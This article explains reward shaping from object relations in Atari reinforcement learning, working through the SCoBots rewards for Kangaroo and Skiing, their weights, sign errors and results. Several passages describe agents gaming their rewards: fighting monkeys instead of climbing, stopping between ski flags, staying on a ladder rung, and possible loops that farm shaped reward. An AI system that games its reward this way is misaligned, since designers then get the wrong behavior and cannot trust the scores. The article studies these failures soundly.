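# Expert-written rewards built from relations between objects

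## How a reward is written as a weighted sum over relations between objects

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment (in a video game, what is on the screen), picks an action and receives a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. Training changes the policy to raise the return, the sum of rewards over an episode, such as one full game. Later rewards usually count for less in this sum. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward 60 steps ahead counts for about 55 percent of its full value, and one 500 steps ahead for less than 1 percent.

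In a game, the environment reward is usually the score, which is often too rare or too crude for an agent to learn the intended behavior from. A person who knows the task can add an expert reward made of quantities that people can understand, such as the distance between a paddle and a ball or the speed of a skier. Adding intermediate rewards to make learning easier is called reward shaping and dates back at least to the 1990s. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) gave it a simple general form for scenes made of objects in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Their method detects the objects, computes relations between them, multiplies each relation by a weight and adds up the results. They tried it on agents that play Atari games, which they named Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents, or SCoBots.

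### What the added reward is for

An expert reward can address three different faults in an environment reward.

Reward sparsity means that the environment gives rewards so rarely that a beginner, who acts more or less at random, hardly ever receives one. In Pong, a table-tennis game in which each side moves a paddle up and down, the agent scores only when the ball gets past the opponent, and a random player rarely manages that. The agent therefore has very little to learn from, even though the goal is sound.

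Another kind of fault is an ill-defined objective, where the agent may receive plenty of reward but the policy that earns the most is one the designer did not want. In the game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs to rescue her joey, but punching monkeys on the way earns more points than the rescue. Longer training does not fix this, because a stronger learner finds the unwanted policy more reliably.

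Credit assignment is difficult when reward comes long after the actions that led to it, or in one lump for many actions. In Skiing, the reward for passing between pairs of flags comes at the end of the run, so the agent cannot easily tell which turns it was for.

When rewards are sparse or late, the environment reward already ranks the policies correctly, so the added reward should speed up learning without changing which policy is best. When the objective is ill-defined, the environment reward favors the wrong policy, so the added reward has to change which policy is best. One formula serves both purposes. Potential-based shaping, a special kind of added reward, guarantees that the best policy stays the same, but an arbitrary weighted sum of relations does not.

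Delfosse and colleagues also discuss goal misalignment, in which an agent learns a side-goal that matches the real goal during training but not later. They found an example in Pong, where agents had learned to follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. Their main remedy is pruning, which is separate from the expert reward but works on the same readable quantities.

### From pixels to relational concepts

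SCoBots split the policy into stages whose outputs a person can inspect. The name comes from concept bottleneck models, which are image classifiers that first identify named concepts, such as an object's color, and then classify the image using only those concepts. The concepts form the "bottleneck" because all the information has to pass through them.

The first stage, the object extractor, turns the most recent screen images into a list of objects, each with its class (ball, own paddle, opponent's paddle), current and previous position, width and height, main color and, in some games, orientation. A relation extractor then applies a fixed set of functions to these objects, and each result is a relational concept. A person chooses the functions beforehand and can add more, so this stage involves no learning. On the poster for the same work, Delfosse and colleagues mention that a language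 model could also supply the functions.

| Relation | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distance per axis | Two objects | Horizontal or vertical separation in pixels, with a sign |
| Euclidean distance | Two objects | Straight-line separation in pixels |
| Speed | One object's current and previous position | Pixels moved per step |
| Velocity | One object's current and previous position | Movement per step on each axis, with direction |
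| Trajectory | Two objects | Where one object projects onto the path of the other |
| Center | Two objects | Midpoint of the shortest line between them |
| Color | One object | A color name, such as red |

Most of these results are numbers and can enter a weighted sum directly. A color name would first have to be converted to a number, for instance 1 for red and 0 for anything else.

The last stage, the action selector, uses the relational concepts to pick an action. During training it is a small neural network with two layers of 64 units. Delfosse and colleagues then use an existing algorithm, VIPER, to convert the network into a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no tests on single concepts. In one state of Skiing, for example, the tree sends the skier right after a last test of whether the flag is more than 15 pixels away horizontally.

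An expert can prune this chain by removing objects or their properties (the score display in Pong), whole relation functions (color), particular pairs to which a function applies (the distance between the two paddles), or redundant actions. Pruning limits what the policy can use to choose an action. The expert reward instead changes which behavior is rewarded during training, and the agent can still use any remaining concept to obtain it. The expert reward is not used after training, so it can affect later behavior only through what the policy has learned.

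How much a policy gains from explicit relations depends on the kind of policy. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relation extractor, their neural network agents got significantly worse in only one game of nine, Seaquest, because a network can learn to subtract one coordinate from another. Decision trees got worse in six games because they cannot do this subtraction. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, found a much larger effect on networks. They trained agents on 13 Atari games and expressed the position and velocity of every object relative to one anchor object, usually the player. On a scale where random play is 0 and a reference human is 1, the average over the middle half of results rose from 0.54 to 1.10 for a transformer, and from 0.62 to 0.77 for a plainer network. The two findings need not conflict, because Delfosse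 and colleagues' SCoBots kept absolute positions alongside the relations, whereas Derstroff and colleagues replaced the absolute positions, so their agents no longer had to learn the same response separately for every place on the screen.

Derstroff and colleagues did not change the reward. What a network can infer by itself hardly matters for an expert-written reward, because the person writing it has to specify the quantity to be rewarded.

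### The formula, and what a weight does

Delfosse and colleagues write the expert reward at step *t* as

$$R^{\text{exp}}(\Gamma_t)=\sum_{g_t\in\Gamma_t}\alpha_{g_t}\cdot g_t$$

where Γ is the set of relational concepts, *g* is the value of one concept at that step, and α is the weight a person has given to it. Each product of weight and concept is a reward term. In practice most weights are zero and one or two terms do the work. The agent then trains on the sum of the environment reward and the expert reward. Because it receives a single total, a unit of reward from closeness to the ball is worth exactly as much to it as a unit from winning a point.

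A positive weight rewards the agent for making a concept larger, and a negative weight rewards it for making the concept smaller. In SCoBots, the distance along each axis is signed, so a ball 30 pixels below the paddle gives +30 and a ball 30 pixels above it gives −30. A negative weight on this distance would penalize the agent when the ball is below the paddle and reward it when the ball is above, so the agent would learn to keep the paddle as far below the ball as it could. A designer who wants the paddle to stay close to the ball has to take the absolute value of the distance first.

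The size of the weight also matters. Suppose the paddle is 30 pixels from the ball and the weight on their absolute distance is −0.01, a number invented for this example. The term is then −0.3 per step. Delfosse and colleagues put the average time from the start of a rally in Pong to the reward at 60 steps. At that distance, the penalties over 60 steps add up to −18, while winning the point earns +1. Discounting makes the imbalance worse because the penalties begin immediately and the point comes at the end. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the penalties are worth about −13.6 at the start of the rally and the point about +0.55.

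At this weight, an agent that cuts its average distance to the ball from 30 pixels to 10 gains 12 over the rally, as much as it would from winning twelve points. The agent then gains mainly by following the ball, and points are a minor extra. A designer who looks only at the concept would miss this, because staying near the ball is a sensible thing to want. With a weight of −0.0001, the penalties over the same rally total −0.18, and the point dominates again. The penalties and the point are equal in size at a weight of about −0.00056, ignoring discounting.

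The weight can determine whether winning earns more total reward than losing. A game of Pong ends when one side has 21 points. Suppose an agent that always stays 30 pixels from the ball either loses 21–0 quickly, at 60 steps per point, or wins 21–0 slowly, at 120 steps per point. With a weight of −0.01 on this distance, the defeat totals −399 and the victory −735, because the victory lasts twice as long and every step adds a penalty. With a weight of −0.0001, the totals are about −25 and +13. A discount of 0.99 weakens this effect because the end of the game is too far off to count for much, but in general a term that is always negative favors ending an episode early wherever the agent can do so.

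Weights also have units. A weight on a distance is in reward per pixel, while a weight on a speed is in reward per (pixel per step). If an object is 100 pixels away and moving at 3 pixels per step, equal weights make the distance term about thirty times as strong as the speed term. The same problem arises in robotics software. mjlab's *Rewards*, the documentation page of a toolkit for training simulated robots, describes a reward manager that adds up named terms, each with its own weight, and treats negative weights as penalties. Its sample configuration gives a weight of 1 to staying alive and −0.0001 to the sum of squared joint forces. The force penalty can still matter with such a small weight because squared forces can be very large.

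The right weight also depends on how often the agent makes decisions. An agent that makes four times as many decisions per second receives a per-step penalty four times as often. By default, mjlab therefore multiplies every term by the duration of a step, so that a task yields the same expected total at 50 steps per second as at 200. The SCoBots formula has no such correction, so a weight chosen for one decision rate would need rescaling for another.

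Atari researchers commonly clip rewards, most often by keeping only the sign of each reward. Clipping the weighted sum this way would turn both −0.3 and −0.003 into −1, erasing the designer's choice of weight. Delfosse and colleagues did not clip rewards when training SCoBots or the image-based agents they compared them to.

The general formula is somewhat narrower than the rewards they wrote with it. It depends only on the current state, though they note that adding the action would be straightforward, and it has no thresholds or conditions. Their Skiing reward, however, depends on how a distance changes between two steps, and their Kangaroo reward contains an if-clause about the platform the player is standing on. The formula also leaves it entirely to the expert to find good weights and to check the ones already chosen.

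### Relations as rewards before and after SCoBots

Rewards built from relations between objects are older than SCoBots. Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2017), in *The Intentional Unintentional Agent*, defined a small formal language for them. Their agent moves a fist across a simulated tabletop and pushes colored blocks around. A property function returns 1 if an object has a property, such as being red, and 0 otherwise. A relation function does the same for a pair of objects: "near" returns 1 when their centers are closer than a set distance. The task "bring a red object near a blue object" then becomes

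$$r(s)=\sum_{o_1,o_2} p_{\text{red}}(o_1)\,p_{\text{blue}}(o_2)\,b_{\text{near}}(o_1,o_2,s)$$

The product is 1 only when the first object in the pair is red, the second is blue and the two are near each other. Multiplying relations together expresses "and", so a reward for gathering three blocks on a pad is 1 when all three are there and 0 until then. A weighted sum would reward each block separately, which gives the agent more to learn from but also lets it stop after gathering the two easy blocks.

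Cabi and colleagues dealt with the resulting sparsity by training many policies at once in one shared network, each with its own relational reward. An agent with only the three-block reward failed, while agents that learned 7 or 43 tasks in parallel succeeded. Unlike the terms of an expert reward, the extra rewards were not added to the main task's total, so they could not change what counted as success on that task.

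Some recent robotics work keeps the hand-chosen relations but uses a learned model to weight them. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) describes each object by quantities such as its distance from the robot's gripper, and trains a network to turn them into a feature of the reward. *GORDON* (2026) learns a reward from demonstrations, using a graph whose edges are distances between objects. This saves the designer from choosing weights such as −0.01 by hand, but the reward no longer has explicit weights that the designer can read.

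### The common set-up and the scores

Delfosse and colleagues trained their agents with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. Each agent trained on 20 million frames with a discount factor of 0.99, and they trained each configuration three times with different random seeds. They kept the best version from each run and tested it on 20 episodes. Each reported score therefore averages 60 episodes from only three training runs, which is few for a method whose results can vary widely between runs.

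The "guided" SCoBots used a pruned set of concepts in every game, and in Kangaroo and Skiing they also had an expert reward. Any gain over the unguided agents in those two games therefore cannot be attributed to the reward alone. Pruning by itself had mixed effects, with guided agents scoring higher than unguided ones in Seaquest (2,411 against 1,055) but lower in Boxing (69 against 97).

To compare games, the researchers use the human-normalized score:

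$$100\times\frac{\text{agent}-\text{random}}{\text{human}-\text{random}}$$

On the normalized scale, random play scores 0 and the reference human scores 100. In Pong, the guided agent's raw score is 17.5, compared with −20.7 for random play and 14.6 for the human, so its normalized score is 108. In Seaquest, its normalized score is only 12, which is still higher than the image-based agent's 4. The scale is misleading when the human scores barely higher than random play. In Boxing, the human scores 4.3 and random play scores 0.1, so a raw score of 97 becomes about 2,300.

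### Where the object data come from

These rewards need a correct list of objects. In their 2024 experiments, Delfosse and colleagues gave the agents a list from OCAtari, a tool that reads objects from the game's memory. To build the tool, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023, *OCAtari*) worked out how the 128 bytes of Atari memory encode each object. They tracked objects on the screen, correlated their positions with each byte, and changed bytes to see what moved. Across seven games, the memory reader scored 94 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both missed and false detections, using a color-based screen reader as the standard. Two neural networks that learn to find objects without labels scored 31 and 77.

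OCAtari leaves out most fixed scenery. For instance, it has no map of the maze in Ms. Pac-Man, so a distance term there would measure straight through the walls.

To test the effect of worse data, Delfosse and colleagues made the extractor miss 5 percent of objects and added Gaussian noise to positions, with a standard deviation of 3 pixels on each axis. The neural network agents learned comparable policies in every game except Kangaroo. The paper does not state whether the expert reward was also computed from the noisy data, which affects how far the result generalizes. If two positions have independent errors of that size, their difference on one axis has an error with a standard deviation of about 4.2 pixels. That is small compared with a distance of 30 pixels but exceeds a speed of 3 pixels per step.

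Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024), in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, replaced the memory reader with a learned object extractor. In Pong their best neural agent scored 16.8, against 19.0 with perfect object data. In Boxing the best score fell from 97 to 65. They trained no agent on Skiing because they considered it a credit assignment problem that needs additional techniques. When they tested the extractor on Skiing, it labeled many trees as the player, so a reward term for the distance between skier and flag would sometimes have measured the distance between a tree and a flag.

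## Kangaroo: rewarding the climb when the score pays for fighting

In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo starts on the lowest of four floors joined by ladders, and her joey waits at the top left of the screen. Monkeys come to punch her and throw things at her. Delfosse and colleagues used a retro-gaming website's description of the game's aim, which is to reach the top floor and free the joey. Agents trained on the score tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys instead, which the researchers say earns more points in total than climbing.

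### Why the score favors staying

In the Dutch manual for the game, Atari (1983) lists 200 points for a punched monkey, 100 for a thrown apple and 200 for a falling apple. Reaching the joey earns the points left on a bonus counter, which starts at 2,000 and loses 100 every five seconds. When the counter reaches zero, the player loses a life. A quick rescue earns nearly as many points as punching ten monkeys, but the player can earn that bonus only once per screen, while new monkeys keep arriving.

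In the code of JAXAtari, a reimplementation of Atari games for fast training, the bonus counter drops by 100 every 256 frames. In the same interval, at most one new monkey and one new falling coconut (the manual's apple) appear, each worth 200 points. A player who stays to fight can therefore gain up to about 400 points for every 100 lost from the bonus.

Discounting further reduces the incentive to complete the rescue. Suppose, for illustration, that the player has to walk 100 pixels to the ladder on each floor. At JAXAtari's speeds, the whole climb takes about 1,200 frames, or 240 decisions at the 5 frames per decision that Delfosse and colleagues report. By then the bonus has fallen to 1,600 points, which their discount factor of 0.99 reduces to about 140 points at the start of the climb. Punching one monkey every 256 frames, with the first punch at frame 256, is worth about 300 points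 at the start.

Training longer on the score only reinforces the fighting. In *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026) trained agents on JAXAtari's Kangaroo for 200 million frames, ten times as long as the SCoBots were trained. Over six seeds, the agents trained on the score alone still mostly dealt with threats. For other agents, a language model used the game manual to write a separate reward for each skill, and these agents reliably learned to move up and collect fruit.

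The estimate above leaves out the monkeys that a player can punch while climbing, and it depends on the discount factor. If distant rewards kept nearly their full value, the agent would do best to fight until the counter was almost empty and then rescue the joey, because the rescue saves a life and opens a new screen with a full counter. Raising the discount factor would therefore bring back the rescue, but unlike longer training, it would also change what the agent optimizes.

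### The reward code, line by line

Delfosse and colleagues printed the code of their expert reward. Its first calculation turns the player's height on the screen into a floor number:

$$\text{floor}=\left\lceil\frac{y-h-16}{48}\right\rceil$$

Here *y* is the player's vertical position, which increases downward, *h* is the player's height in pixels, and the brackets mean rounding up. The number 48 is the spacing between floors. With JAXAtari's positions and a player 24 pixels tall, the formula gives:

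| Where the player stands | *y* | Before rounding | Floor number | Rewarded direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom floor | 148 | 2.25 | 3 | Right |
| Next floor up | 100 | 1.25 | 2 | Left |
| Floor below the joey | 52 | 0.25 | 1 | Right |
| Top floor | 4 | −0.75 | 0 | Left |

On even-numbered floors, the reward is the number of pixels the player has moved left since the last step, and on odd-numbered floors it is the number moved right. Moving the other way gives a negative reward of the same size. The code then subtracts one fifth of the change in *y*. Because *y* falls as the player rises, climbing earns a fifth of a point per pixel and descending loses the same amount.

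The reward is zero if the episode has just started or the player has just crashed. A crashed player reappears at the start, and without this check the code would count the change of position as movement. A player who reappeared 100 pixels to the left on the bottom floor would lose 100 points.

A player who starts at *x* = 23 on the bottom floor and walks 100 pixels right to a ladder at *x* = 123 earns a reward of 100. Climbing 48 pixels to the next floor earns 48/5 = 9.6. The rewarded direction then changes, so walking 100 pixels left to the next ladder earns another 100, and the second climb earns another 9.6. After a third walk and climb, the player is on the top floor with a total of 328.8.

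The horizontal part makes up 300 of that total. Although the goal is to get higher, this is sensible because the agent spends most of its time walking, and a reward for climbing alone would give it no guidance between ladders. The combined reward also has to be large enough to matter next to the game's unclipped points. The full climb earns about as much as punching one and a half monkeys. Discounted over the same 240 decisions, it is worth about 130, which raises the value of climb and rescue together from roughly 140 to 270. That is close to the 300 for staying at the bottom, and a climber can still punch monkeys on the way. The code has no explicit weight on horizontal movement, but leaving it at 1 is still a choice, and by this estimate a weight of 0.1 might have been too small to change the agent's behavior.

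### Why the reward needs an "if"

In the main text of their paper, Delfosse and colleagues describe the added reward as based on the distance from the mother to the joey. The code instead rewards movement in a direction that depends on the floor, and the joey does not appear in it.

A plain distance penalty would have worked badly. The player starts at the bottom left, almost directly below the joey, and has to walk away from it to reach the first ladder. If the joey is 144 pixels straight above the start, walking 100 pixels right to the ladder increases the straight-line distance to about 175. The penalty would discourage this walk, and the agent could reduce it by waiting below the joey. No fixed weight on horizontal movement would solve this, because moving right is progress on one floor and a step back on the next.

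The fix is a condition that selects the sign. A designer could move this condition into a new relational concept, such as "progress along the route", and give that concept a single weight. The formula would then be a weighted sum again, but the function that computes the concept would still contain the condition.

The condition also assumes that floors are 48 pixels apart and that the way up alternates between right and left. JAXAtari stores separate platform and ladder positions for each of the game's three screens, and a rule written for one layout may send the agent the wrong way on another. The condition could refer to the ladder instead. *BlendRL* (2024) uses rules of this kind to choose actions, such as going right if the player is to the left of a ladder on the same level. A reward for approaching the ladder under that condition would still work on a different layout, provided that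 the agent identifies the right ladder. *GRAIL* (2026) shows that agents can easily get this wrong when they learn such concepts themselves.

### Can the agent collect the reward without climbing?

An agent can exploit an added reward if it can return to where it started with a net gain and repeat the trip. Walking 10 pixels right and then 10 pixels left on the bottom floor earns +10 and then −10. Going up a ladder and back down earns +9.6 and then −9.6. These simple loops cancel because the code rewards changes of position and penalizes undoing them.

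A reward for being in a good place can lead an agent to stay there instead of moving on. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent in Montezuma's Revenge, another Atari game with ladders, whose learned reward function rewarded it for being at the top of a ladder it had to climb on the way to a key. The agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. The Kangaroo code gives no reward to a player who stands still on a ladder.

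The code has a weakness where two floors are connected at both ends. The agent could walk right along the lower floor, climb the right-hand ladder, walk left along the upper floor and go down the left-hand ladder. The climb and descent cancel out, but both walks earn a reward. With ladders 100 pixels apart, each lap would earn 200, and two laps would earn more than the whole climb to the joey. The reward avoids this problem only if each pair of neighboring floors has a single connection, which the code doesn't check.

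Jumping opens a smaller loophole. In JAXAtari, a jump lifts the player by up to 16 pixels, from *y* = 148 to 132 on the bottom floor. At that height the formula gives floor 2 instead of 3, so for about eight frames the code rewards movement to the left. An agent could drift two or three pixels left at the top of the jump, land, and walk the same distance back to the right, earning reward in both directions. The gain is at most about 6 per jump, far less per second than the reward for walking to the ladder. But the agent can repeat this for as long as the counter lasts, and with little discounting the total could exceed the reward for the climb.

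Two other gaps arise when the player's position resets. An agent that loses a life partway up keeps the reward it has earned and could earn it again on the next life, though the number of lives limits this. The printed check also does not cover the start of a new screen, where JAXAtari puts the player back at the bottom left. Read literally, the code would treat that reset as a walk in the wrong direction and a long descent, and subtract about 129 points just after a successful rescue.

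Delfosse and colleagues report no exploits of this kind, and their agents' high completion rate suggests that none became the main strategy. The rescue bonus helps because it remains part of the total reward and is much larger than the gain from a few hops.

### Results

The guided SCoBots completed the level in 100 percent of the evaluation. The unguided ones and the image-based agents did not complete it. Their scores on the game's own points were:

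| Player | Game version | Score | Human-normalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided SCoBots | v5 | 4,050 | 134 |
| Unguided SCoBots | v5 | 2,777 | 91 |
| Image-based agent | v5 | 790 | 25 |
| Image-based agent | v4 | 13,297 | 444 |
| Human | – | 3,035 | 100 |

The completion result is the stronger evidence because it measures the behavior that the designers wanted. But it does not separate the effect of the expert reward from that of the pruning, which in Kangaroo also left the guided agents only 8 of the 18 actions. The agents could punch while standing still, but Delfosse and colleagues had removed every action that combines a punch with a movement, which alone could make fighting less attractive. They report no agent with the expert reward and all 18 actions, or with the 8 actions and no expert reward.

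The scores raise a more basic doubt about whether fighting earns more than climbing. If it did, the guided agents' rescues should have lowered their scores, yet they averaged 1,273 points more than the unguided agents. The size of that gap is uncertain because the unguided agents' scores had a spread of about 1,332 points over only three training runs. But nothing in the v5 results shows a fighter outscoring a climber. The unguided agents may have got stuck with a policy that was poor even by the score, while the expert reward helped the guided agents find a better one. That would make Kangaroo partly a problem of exploration or delay, and less clearly one of an ill-defined objective.

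Delfosse and colleagues write that the deep (image-based) agents, and especially the unguided SCoBots, reach relatively high normalized scores without completing levels. That description fits a score of 91 but not one of 25. It fits the older v4 version much better, where the image-based agent scored 13,297. An agent could in principle reach such a total by fighting without climbing, since three lives allow 60 drops of the counter, and 400 points for each would make 24,000. But the paper gives no completion rate for the v4 agents, so we cannot tell from their scores whether fighting was the better strategy.

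The v4 agents learned from a different objective than the v5 agents, as well as in a different version of the game. According to the Farama Foundation's *Kangaroo*, the reference page for the game environment, v5 repeats the previous action with a probability of 25 percent, and v4 never does. Delfosse and colleagues also clipped rewards for the v4 agents. Under clipping, an 800-point pineapple counts no more than a 100-point strawberry, and a rescue bonus awarded all at once would count no more than a single punch.

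Another test would be to remove the fighting. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) introduces a version of Kangaroo without monkeys or coconuts, so the player can walk safely to the joey. An agent that has learned to pursue the joey should still reach it. Failure would be harder to interpret, because an agent might also fail by adapting badly to an unfamiliar screen. The paper acknowledges this problem for such tests in general.

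### Manual or score: who states the aim?

The description that Delfosse and colleagues quote puts the rescue before the score, but other descriptions do the reverse. The Farama Foundation describes the object as scoring as many points as possible while rescuing the baby, and Delfosse and colleagues used the same wording a year earlier in the appendix to *OCAtari*. The Farama Foundation also publishes recorded games by an agent trained with PPO and labels them expert data.

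Atari's manual supports both readings. The stated aim is to help the mother reach her captive young, and a faster rescue earns more points. But Atari also advises players to stay on each screen long enough to pick fruit and ring the bell three times, because the rescue bonus falls so slowly. Each ring replaces the picked fruit with more valuable fruit. If all three pieces return each time, a screen holds 4,200 points in fruit, more than twice the largest rescue bonus. A good player, by this advice, takes detours but still rescues the joey at the end.

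All of these descriptions include the rescue, so an agent that stays on the bottom floor until time runs out fails under every one of them, which is a good reason to correct it. The descriptions differ on what else a player should do with the time, and the expert reward is fairly neutral on that question. An agent that detours for fruit loses some reward on the way out and regains it on the way back, so the detour mainly delays it.

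The choice depends on what the agent is for. Researchers who use Atari games to compare learning algorithms need a common measure, and everyone can compute the score. By that measure, an agent that finds an unexpected way to earn points has succeeded. If the game is instead a model of a task with a purpose, the researcher has to state that purpose, and the score is then a proxy reward. Delfosse and colleagues use both standards in the same paper, ranking agents by normalized score across nine games and judging Kangaroo by level completion. Emunds and colleagues also report the environment's return separately from performance on goals drawn from the manual.

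In Kangaroo, the designers chose the aim, wrote a reward for it and measured success by it. The 100 percent completion rate is good evidence that the agents learned what the designers asked for, but not that the designers were right to prefer the rescue to the score. A player who followed Atari's tip about the fruit might have written a different reward.

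## Skiing: rewarding progress to the gates before the final score arrives

In Skiing, the player steers a skier down a slope and tries to pass through gates, each formed by a pair of flags. A faster run through more gates scores higher, so the goal is clearer than in Kangaroo, where people could disagree about what a good player should do given how the game is scored. Skiing is difficult because the reward for a good turn arrives long after the turn.

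### Why the final payment teaches so little

Delfosse and colleagues describe an environment reward with two parts. At every step, the agent loses 3 to 7 points for elapsed time. (They give the unit as seconds, but a step of five frames lasts less than a tenth of a second, so hundredths of a second are more likely.) At the end of the run, the agent receives one large reward in proportion to the number of gates passed.

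Suppose that a run takes 400 steps, with a penalty of 5 points per step, and that each of 20 gates is worth 500 points, all awarded at the end. A perfect run then earns 10,000 points for its gates. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Delfosse and colleagues used, those points are worth about 180 at the start, or 9 per gate. A turn near the top that gains a gate therefore counts for less than two steps of time penalty, while the same turn 50 steps before the finish counts for about 300 points.

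Even without discounting, the final reward doesn't show which turns earned it. A beginner who passes seven gates gets the same 3,500 points whichever seven they were. If that is better than usual, the learning algorithm tends to make all the actions of the run more likely, including the turns that missed a gate. These errors take a great many runs to average out.

The time penalty is immediate, but it gives almost no guidance either. An agent that stands still forever loses 5 points per step, for a discounted total of 500. An agent that skis to the bottom in 400 steps without passing any gates loses 491, only 9 points less.

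### The agent that stopped between the flags

To steer the skier toward the gates, Delfosse and colleagues first added a reward made only of the horizontal distances to the next two flags:

$$R_1^{\text{exp}} = D(\text{Player},\text{Flag}_1).x + D(\text{Player},\text{Flag}_2).x$$

The agent learned to place itself between the flags and stop there.

As printed, the formula would reward a skier for being far from the flags. The behavior the researchers saw makes sense only if the distances are unsigned and their weight is negative. Delfosse and colleagues also wrote an expert reward for Pong, and its printed formula has the same problem. They describe a reward that shrinks as the paddle gets farther from the ball, but the formula is just the distance between the two.

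With unsigned distances and a weight of −1, the penalty is the sum of the skier's horizontal distances to the two flags. If the flags are at *x* = 60 and *x* = 90, a skier at 75 is 15 pixels from each, and a skier at 65 is 5 pixels from one and 25 from the other. The sum is 30 anywhere between the flags and larger outside them, for example 50 at *x* = 50. The penalty is therefore smallest between the flags, but the term doesn't reward the skier for continuing downhill.

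A skier loses more points per step by moving than by standing still. Suppose the flags of the next gate stand at 100 and 130. When a skier at 75 passes the first gate, the next two flags are 25 and 55 pixels away, so the total jumps from 30 to 80. The skier has to steer right to bring it back down. If every gate is offset like this, the total averages about 55 on the way down the slope. Including the 5 points lost for time, a moving skier loses about 60 points per step and a stationary one 35.

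With 400 steps left to the finish and a discount factor of 0.99, the agent loses about 5,900 points if it keeps skiing and 3,500 if it stands still forever. The gates are worth only 180 points from that distance, too few to make up the difference, so the agent was right to stop, given the reward it had.

A smaller weight on the distances could reverse this. In the example, skiing on becomes the better choice once the weight is closer to zero than about −0.08. But it is better only because of the reward at the end, which the agent could not learn from in the first place. Replacing the two distances with one distance to the midpoint of the gate would steer the skier more precisely but leave it standing there.

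### Two formulas for the repair

Delfosse and colleagues corrected the behavior by adding a second term for the skier's downhill speed, $R_2^{\text{exp}} = V(\text{Player}).y$. That is the account in their appendix. The main text gives a different formula:

$$R^{\text{exp}}=\sum_{o\in\{\text{Flag}_1,\text{Flag}_2\}} D(\text{Player},o)^t-D(\text{Player},o)^{t-1}+V(\text{Player}).y$$

In the main-text version, the superscripts stand for time steps, so each flag contributes the change in distance since the last step. A skier who stands still gets nothing from the distance terms. One who moves from *x* = 20 to *x* = 75 reduces the total distance to the flags from 110 to 30 and should gain 80 points, whether this takes 10 steps or 50. This reward is close to potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged. The appendix version instead penalizes the skier for its position at every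 step, even when it stands still.

The sign is again unclear. If the skier's distance from a flag falls from 40 pixels to 35, the printed difference is −5, which penalizes the approach. The text describes a reward for progress toward the flags, so either the order of the two distances or the sign of the weight must be reversed.

The formula also has no brackets to show where the sum ends. If the sum includes the speed term, the skier is rewarded for speed twice, once for each flag. For a skier who gets 2 pixels closer to both flags and moves 3 pixels downhill, the reward is 7 if speed counts once and 10 if it counts twice. The speed term may also fail to capture how fast the skier is going. SCoBots compute velocity from positions on the screen, so if the slope scrolls past a skier who stays at the same height on the screen, the computed velocity is zero.

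A larger uncertainty is how the code computes the reward when the skier passes a gate and the next pair of flags becomes the target. If it subtracts the old total of 30 from the new total of 80, the skier loses 50 points for passing the gate and earns them back by steering to the next one. Over a whole run these gains and losses cancel, so a skier who ignores the gates collects about as much from the distance terms as one who passes them all. If the code skips the subtraction when the target changes, every gate adds a gain. Delfosse and colleagues printed their code for Kangaroo but only formulas for Skiing, so their paper does not show which method they used.

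The choice between the two formulas also affects whether the speed term can get the skier moving. At 3 pixels per step and a weight of 1, speed earns 3 points per step. That is enough when the distance terms cancel over the run, but it does not offset the extra 25 points per step that a moving skier loses under the appendix version. Unless speed had a much larger weight, the switch from distances to changes in distance may have contributed as much to the repair as the speed term, the only correction the appendix mentions.

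### Results

| Player | Score | Standard deviation | Human-normalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided SCoBots (v5) | −6,530 | 3,326 | 83 |
| Unguided SCoBots (v5) | −23,004 | 10,333 | −46 |
| Image-based agent (v5) | −23,004 | 10,333 | −46 |
| Image-based agent (v4) | −22,983 | 10,333 | −46 |
| Image-based agent, original PPO paper | −13,901 | – | 25 |
| Random play | −17,098 | – | 0 |
| Human | −4,336 | – | 100 |

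Delfosse and colleagues write that the guided agents reach human scores. Their normalized score of 83 is close to that, but the standard deviation is 26 points. If this measures the differences between the three training runs, the reward could have worked very well in two of them, with scores of about −4,200, slightly better than the human, and rather poorly in the third, with a score of about −11,200.

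The unguided SCoBots and the image-based agents have the same average score and standard deviation to the last digit, although the SCoBots learn from object lists and the others from pixels. Both may have ended up in the same few useless policies, such as standing still until the game stops, or someone may have copied a number into the wrong column. Their average is worse than random play, but the standard deviation is so large that, if it covers three runs, at least one of them must have beaten random play. The original PPO paper's agent also beat random play without an expert reward.

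The gap between guided and unguided agents is 16,474 points, about 2.6 times its standard error under the same assumption about the runs. With three runs on each side, that is suggestive but not conclusive. The score also combines time and gates, and the researchers don't report gates separately, so the results don't show directly whether the skier learned to pass them.

As in Kangaroo, pruning could explain part of the gap. The guided agents' list of concepts was limited to the two closest objects, so much less scenery could distract them. Skiing was also the only game in which the guided agents kept the "center" relation, which can give the midpoint between two flags. The image-based agents learned from the game's reward alone, although they could have learned from the same expert reward.

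### Revising a reward by watching the agent

The researchers designed the Skiing reward by trial and error. They wrote a term, watched what the agent did and added another. Delfosse and colleagues call this practice very common, and two studies support them. Eight research groups explained their process for *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), and all of them had started with a linear reward and then changed its weights or attributes until the agent drove acceptably. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 experts and found that 92 percent had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

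Watching the agent exposed a real fault in Skiing that most people would have wanted fixed. But a designer who keeps revising a reward until one agent behaves well may produce a reward that suits only that agent. Booth and colleagues call this reward overfitting. A reward is overfit to a learning set-up (an algorithm, its settings and an environment) if it beats some other reward in that set-up but loses to it across a wider range of set-ups.

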